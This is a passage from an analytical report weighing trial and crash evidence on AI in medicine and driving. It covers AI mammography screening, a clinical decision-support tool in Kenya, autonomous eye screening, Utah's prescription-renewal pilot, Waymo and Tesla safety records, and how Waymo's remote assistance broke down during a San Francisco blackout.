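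The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two readers without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

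| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women that screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers with AI (82) than without it (93), but chance could easily produce a gap of 11.

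The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, the detection rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for at least that long. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did only harm. Sensitivity rises in both cases, and as Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The best-established benefit is the 44% cut in reading, with no visible harm to the women.

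Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers for every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

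Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised, and the AI group had more normal-looking mammograms. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment being right. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign of remaining bias, though some of them work for the company that makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were at a very early stage and may never spread, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

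PRAIM is more useful for showing what the radiologists and the software each contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers in the AI group. They also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among them.

Those 20 cancers are a rough estimate of how many would be missed if the software cleared normal mammograms alone. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, so reading each once took about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. They also called back 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that with automatic clearance, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. A programme short of radiologists might save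 more lives by spending those hours on difficult scans.

The number of missed cancers could be higher than 20, however. Radiologists in the AI group could see which mammograms the software had tagged "normal" and may have read them less carefully. In the control group, where nobody saw the tag, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 such mammograms, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. That difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the two sets of mammograms may have differed. But it is a reason to have people read a random sample of the cleared mammograms without knowing the software's conclusion.

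### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has completed three years of training and an internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

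Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated notes from a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These gains came from coaching as well as the software. In the first month, treatment errors were only about 4% lower, which could be chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then began coaching them and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

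However, the physicians rated notes, so a clinician who writes fuller notes may look better without treating anyone differently. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they felt no better, a difference that could again be due to chance.

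A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and measured treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

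The result was weak partly because nearly all these patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can improve little. Detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The two-week follow-up was also short. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool alerted a clinician, Njeri, to a child's heart condition, which a specialist later confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A child sent home with such a condition might seem no worse after 14 days, so the trial could have counted a missed diagnosis as a success.

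The clinicians also disregarded much sound advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Automation bias was evidently not the main problem. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to see how it performed in ordinary conditions. The tool cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit would make it worth having.

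### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that screens for this eye disease without a specialist. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs an eye doctor. Sánchez summarises the main trial behind that decision, which included 900 people with diabetes. The software detected 87.2% of cases of the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it.

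A good specialist might do better than the AI, but only for patients who go to one. In the ACCESS trial, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 young Americans with diabetes either had the AI examination during a routine visit or received a referral and education about eye disease. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people in the AI group with an abnormal result, 16 went on to see an eye doctor.

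Software that examines patients in the clinic could be far better for them than referral to a more accurate specialist elsewhere, because many patients don't follow the referral. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and 22% of all patients follow a referral to a specialist who never makes a mistake. The specialist finds 22 cases. Software that examines everyone finds 87, and if 64% of those patients then see a specialist, 56 of them get there. The software also sends 84 healthy people for an examination they don't need.

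Much of this gain comes from putting a camera in the clinic, though, and a human could read the photographs later. England has done this nationally for years, and about 80% of the people invited attend. A trial in Rwanda by Mathenge and colleagues (2022) better isolates the value of autonomy. Among patients who needed a referral, 52% of those who heard the software's result at once went to a specialist within a month, compared with 40% of those who waited a few days for a human grader's result. This gap of 12 percentage points is a fairer estimate of what a country that already had cameras and graders would lose by banning autonomy, and a country without graders would lose much more.

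Autonomy can also free specialists' time. Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 working days at an eye clinic in Bangladesh to run with or without the software. Each specialist completed 1.59 visits per hour with diabetic patients on days with the software and 1.14 on days without it, a 40% increase. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, so an independent replication would be useful. None of these trials measured how many people kept their sight.

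### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing autonomous AI on a task where a mistake reaches the patient more directly. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

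The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, a physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. The pilot thus moves from level 5 to level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a doctor.

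Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still checked everything in advance. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. At these rates, the agent would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. In the second stage, those 65 renewals would reach the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them.

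How bad that would be depends on what the disagreements were about. Preferring 30 days to 90 is a much smaller disagreement than objecting to a dangerous interaction. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop, and the state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians review every recommendation only in the first stage.

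The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the agent should need access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the agent would depend on the patient to mention, for example, a poor kidney test that might lead a doctor to refuse to renew a blood-pressure drug. Doctors often renew prescriptions without the full record too, so the fair comparison is with what they actually do. Because the pilot has no comparison group, it can't show whether the agent does worse than those doctors, or how many patients would have run out of medicine without the agent.

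### A stethoscope that few doctors used

An AI tool can also fail because people don't use it. The TRICORDER trial, led by researchers at Imperial College London, gave 96 British general practices a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical signals, while 109 other practices continued with usual care. Software checked the recordings for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. Doctors decided which patients to examine with the stethoscope and what to do about the results.

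Over a year, the practices with the device did not find significantly more heart failure than the others. By the end, about 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or used it rarely. Doctors examined more than 12,000 patients with it, under 2% of the people registered at those practices. Even if the device doubled detection in that group, the practice-wide total would hardly change unless doctors had chosen the patients most likely to be ill.

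Patients in the trial whom doctors examined with the device were 2.3 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients elsewhere. This figure probably overstates the device's effect, because doctors are more likely to use a special stethoscope when a patient is breathless, and breathless patients are more likely to have heart failure. Comparing whole practices avoids this bias, but it measures the combined effect of the device and doctors' willingness to use it. That combined effect is more useful to a health service deciding whether to buy 10,000 of the devices.

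False alarms may have discouraged the doctors. Further tests showed that about two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That rate may be acceptable for a serious disease, but each alarm gave a busy doctor more work.

### Detection after months with AI

Doctors who use a tool every day may come to need it. The only direct measurement of this so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can point these out on the screen, and it clearly helps while it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez summarises, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

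Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI software was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with an interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

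Deskilling would explain the fall, but so would other changes between the two periods. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate in those 734 procedures was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% recorded before the centres had any AI. If lost skill were the whole explanation, it would have had to cancel the software's entire benefit within three months. Differences in workload or patients seem likely to account for at least part of the fall, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

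Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct study of skill loss from medical AI, so nobody seems to have confirmed or refuted the result. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for months, then test them all without it. It should test them again a few weeks later, because a doctor who has become less attentive may recover much faster than one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

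If the fall is real, occasional use of AI is the worst policy. Suppose the software raises detection by nine percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by six when it is off. A hospital would find fewer adenomas than before unless it used the software in at least 40% of colonoscopies. It would also need a plan for when the software stopped working.

In the Kenyan study, by contrast, the share of visits in which a clinician's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over about eleven weeks among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool apparently learned to avoid mistakes before the software caught them, though they may only have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Penda's tool comments after the clinician has written something, while the colonoscopy software points out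 growths as the doctor looks for them. Commenting afterwards might preserve skill better, but nobody has tested Penda's clinicians with the tool switched off.

### Why some arrangements did better

The arrangements with the clearest benefits changed what happened by default. In Sweden, a mammogram with a low score went to one radiologist without anyone having to decide that day whether to trust the software. In the American diabetes clinic, the eye examination was part of the visit. By contrast, doctors had to choose to use the British stethoscope. Penda's alerts appeared automatically, but clinicians still had to change a plan they might already have explained to the patient. Penda found that advice came too late once the patient had left for the pharmacy, so it moved the checks to run as the clinician finished each part of the notes.

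The tasks also differed, so the default may not explain all of the difference in results. Engineers trained the software for mammograms and retinal photographs to answer one main question. Primary care involves hundreds of conditions, and most patients get better anyway.

Another advantage of screening is that a false alarm leads to a better test. If the software wrongly suspects cancer, further scans or a biopsy will usually clear the woman before anyone treats her. If an AI agent wrongly renews a prescription, only an alert pharmacist might catch the error before it reaches the patient. But there is also no second check when screening software wrongly clears someone, and the mistake may go unnoticed for two years. So it makes sense to grant autonomy by type of answer as well as by task. Utah already does something like this by letting the agent approve renewals but requiring it to pass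 doubtful cases to a physician.

### Rare failures, new versions and other hospitals

Even large trials provide little evidence about rare disasters. If Utah's first 250 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without harm, it could still be 0.24%, or 240 cases in every 100,000. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial could not detect rare severe harms, although it found no sign of danger. Utah's staged design is sensible, and a clean record at the end would justify wider use, but only with continued monitoring.

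Trials also often test software that is out of date by the time the results appear. MASAI finished enrolling in 2022 and published its final results in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, more of these cancers would then go to two readers. The newer version did no better on interval cancers. So the update would probably help, but mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

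Moving AI software to another hospital can cause more trouble than updating it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software at British screening services. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software raised cancer detection from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that it needed new thresholds. No woman was at risk, because nobody acted on the software's output.

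Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors were in the loop throughout, but each saw only one alert at a time and could not count the sepsis patients the model missed. The hospitals could have counted them, since they knew which patients had developed sepsis.

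## Crash and service records of automated driving

Road crashes are easier to count than missed cases of sepsis, because police forces and insurers already record them. Driving is also the one safety-critical domain where restricted, shared and autonomous systems run side by side in public. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades these systems by what the driver still has to do:

- Level 0: The person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
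- Level 1: The car controls either its speed or its steering.
- Level 2, or partial automation: The car controls both, and the driver must watch the road all the time.
- Level 3: The car drives itself in certain conditions, but a driver must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: The car needs no driver within set limits, such as a mapped area or certain weather.
- Level 5: The car needs no driver anywhere.

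Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore concerns emergency braking, partial automation and Level 4 taxis.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The study, by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. It excludes freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

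Deciding which crashes to count was difficult because companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this standard in Waymo's driverless miles.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
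|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

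The result depends on a subjective judgment about which incidents a reasonable person would report. The researchers dismissed 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo would have looked much worse than human drivers. But Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the dismissed incidents. Counting that share of Waymo's dismissed incidents would add about 49 crashes and still leave its rate 44% below the human rate.

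Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271 million driverless miles in five areas by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about three such crashes instead of the 58 expected from human drivers. In Austin, where its cars had by then driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer crashes with injuries. On these figures, Waymo easily meets the requirement of the permissive policy in RAND's model, that automated cars be 10% safer than the average driver.

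### The human benchmark

Any such percentage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison, and the two studies use very different rates. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the dense neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The first adjustment multiplies the rate by about 1.5, so the weighting probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

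Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but a sceptic can leave them out. Waymo's own count for San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is a reduction of 47% from the lower human figure, instead of 90%. This is only a rough check because the two numbers cover different years, but Waymo's crash rate is still much lower even when the comparison uses the figure less favourable to Waymo from each side.

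Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. If such drivers drove 5% of the miles and caused 40% of the injury crashes, excluding them would lower the human rate across all Waymo's areas from 3.77 to about 2.4 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 72% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo points out that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers, or of taxi drivers, who would be the fairest comparison for a taxi service.

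Human-driven cars are also older on average, but this seems to have little effect on the comparison. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed had nobody inside. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

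Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of their fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, a rate that would produce only about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. The results also provide little evidence about driving in snow, which is scarce in all of these cities, or on freeways, where Waymo has driven only limited distances. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised similar objections, since the cars stay on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

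The results also apply only to Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, and a company with a bad record has little reason to publish its mileage. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors closed, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same federal data, but without its mileage nobody can compare its crash rate with Waymo's.

### What crash counts leave out

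Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a van, the crash does not count. The same limit applies to police data on human drivers, so the rule is fair to both, but it would miss a danger specific to cars that stop in odd places. The crash rate also omits traffic violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

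Total crashes can rise even if crashes per mile fall, because people may travel more. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. Empty trips are unlikely to add that much driving. But when a robotaxi replaces a bus ride or a walk, nearly all of its crashes are additional.

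The largest omission from crash databases is the harm caused when a car blocks the road without crashing. A stalled robotaxi can delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die.

### Partial automation

Level 2 systems leave the driver in charge of a car that mostly drives itself. IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that these systems prevent crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction, and it made no significant difference in BMWs either.

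Insurance claims data include scrapes in car parks, which could hide a benefit of partial automation on fast roads. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. Nissan Rogues with warnings and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues without them, and Rogues that also had partial automation did so 62% less often.

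Despite this difference, Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a safety benefit. The difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. It was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have decent headlights. The data do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars were between five and 11 years old when the study appeared, so newer systems might do better.

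### Tesla and driver attention

The best-known Level 2 system is Tesla's Autopilot. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in 2021 because Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. The inquiry moved to its final stage in June 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings.

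NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that allowed them to do so little. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued.

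These drivers had a harder task than participants in the handover experiments, who heard a warning when they had to take over. A Level 2 driver often has to notice the danger without a warning, after the car has handled everything for hours.

Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can drive on city streets, but a driver must watch it constantly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in sun glare, airborne dust and similar conditions. The system relies entirely on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when they can no longer see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Relying on deferral is dangerous under distribution shift because whatever impairs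 the cameras can also keep the car from detecting that it needs help.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars and is one of three concurrent investigations of the system, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Another, begun in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA was then reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

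Tesla also now runs taxis without a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how the company certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The agency opened both files in autumn 2026, and neither contains a finding against the company.

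Counts like these can reveal a defect but not a crash rate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal records. That number could be high or low, depending on how far people drove with the systems on. NHTSA also suspects it does not know of every crash, because crashes could not be identified consistently from Tesla's own data.

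### Whether shared control is worse than either neighbor

Taken at face value, the records are better for systems with the least and the most autonomy than for those in between, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Emergency braking, which acts only briefly and leaves the driving to the person, roughly halves rear-end crashes. Driverless taxis have far fewer crashes than human drivers. Partial automation has no proven benefit and has been involved in a series of deadly crashes in which drivers were not paying attention.

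But the lack of a proven benefit does not mean the system makes driving less safe. Suppose drivers have it on for 30% of their freeway miles, and it raises their risk by a third during those miles. Their overall freeway crash rate would rise by 10%, which a difference in headlights could easily hide. A benefit of the same size would be equally hard to detect. For those cars, the insurance studies rule out little beyond a large effect in either direction.

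Comparing partial automation with Waymo is even harder because the roads differ. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so crashes per mile were about 68% lower on interstates than elsewhere. If a system that prevented no crashes were used only on interstates, and its maker compared its crash rate with the rate on all other roads, it would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes. The IIHS study also found an advantage of about two-thirds for Waymo, but it avoided this problem by excluding freeways for both sides.

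Tesla has long claimed that its cars crash far less often with its systems on. An analysis that Cicchino cites found a smaller gap after adjusting for freeway driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation.

Drivers and cars differ too. People who buy an expensive driver-assistance package may be older or more careful than average, and they tend to switch it on when driving is easy. Waymo's cars have laser and radar sensors that Tesla's do not, so they might well be safer even with an inattentive person at the wheel.

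The cleanest test would compare the same car on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and 25 of its 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened with a person supervising. But it publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate for supervised driving. The two rates would still be hard to compare, because companies use supervisors when they test new software or start driving in new cities.

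On current evidence, partial automation looks like a poor way to reduce crashes, but nobody has shown that it is worse than ordinary driving in a car with emergency braking.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars also get some help from people. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a question to a remote assistant, who sees its camera feeds and replies. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress these staff advise the cars and have never driven one on US roads. Some could make a stopped car creep forward at two miles per hour, but Waymo says this has happened only in training.

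This is a form of deferral, and it is much less demanding for the person than Level 2. The assistant does not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because the car signals when it needs help. The car can also wait for the answer, so the assistant does not have to intervene within five seconds.

Waymo's crash record is thus the combined record of its cars and assistants, and outsiders can't tell how much the assistants contribute. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that.

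The arrangement also raises a question about the SAE levels. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. The distinction makes little difference on most trips, but it mattered a great deal on 20 December 2025.

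### The San Francisco blackout

That day, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, but in some cases a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and stayed where it was until somebody answered.

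For the first few hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Cars waited at dark junctions on streets already in disorder, and some blocked other Waymos. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

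The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the figure does not mean that 1,500 robotaxis stalled, as some accounts claimed. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 such cases. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

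City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. Waymo said at the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but would not disclose how many it has for each car on the road.

### Why the safeguard failed

An example with invented numbers shows how the queue could build up. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, each request takes an assistant one minute, and each car normally sends one request every two hours. The assistants receive about seven requests a minute and can answer 20, so hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. Requests rise to 40 a minute, so the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests.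 By then, about 400 cars are standing still, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

A company can run a large fleet with few assistants only if the cars need help at different times. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. This limit applies to any safeguard that relies on a shared pool of people, such as having every insulin pump on a ward alert the same nurse when its readings look odd.

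Smith, writing before Waymo had explained what happened, suspected that companies also manage such queues badly. If one robotaxi is blocking five others, the assistants should deal with it first, but it is difficult for software to prioritize that car if it treats every car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

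That seems mostly right, but the cars' rule for asking was part of the problem. In the off-switch model, a machine should ask less often as asking becomes more disruptive. Waymo's cars kept waiting for confirmation however long it took, even when the delay grew from a few seconds to long enough to block a junction. A rule that took account of the queue would have kept more of them moving. But it would also have sent cars across dark junctions without confirmation when other drivers were behaving most erratically, which might have caused a few crashes.

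### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars and wanted to be cautious. It has since added an alert for surges in questions about dark signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Its product director said the company can now message the whole fleet, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

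In the example above, letting cars cross nine out of ten dark junctions without asking would cut requests from 40 a minute to four. Doubling the number of assistants would only just meet the original demand, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo responded to this failure of oversight by giving the cars more autonomy, which was probably the right remedy, given that they had already crossed thousands of dark signals.

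But it solves only the problem of dark signals, not the general problem of many cars needing help at once. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. In November, the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

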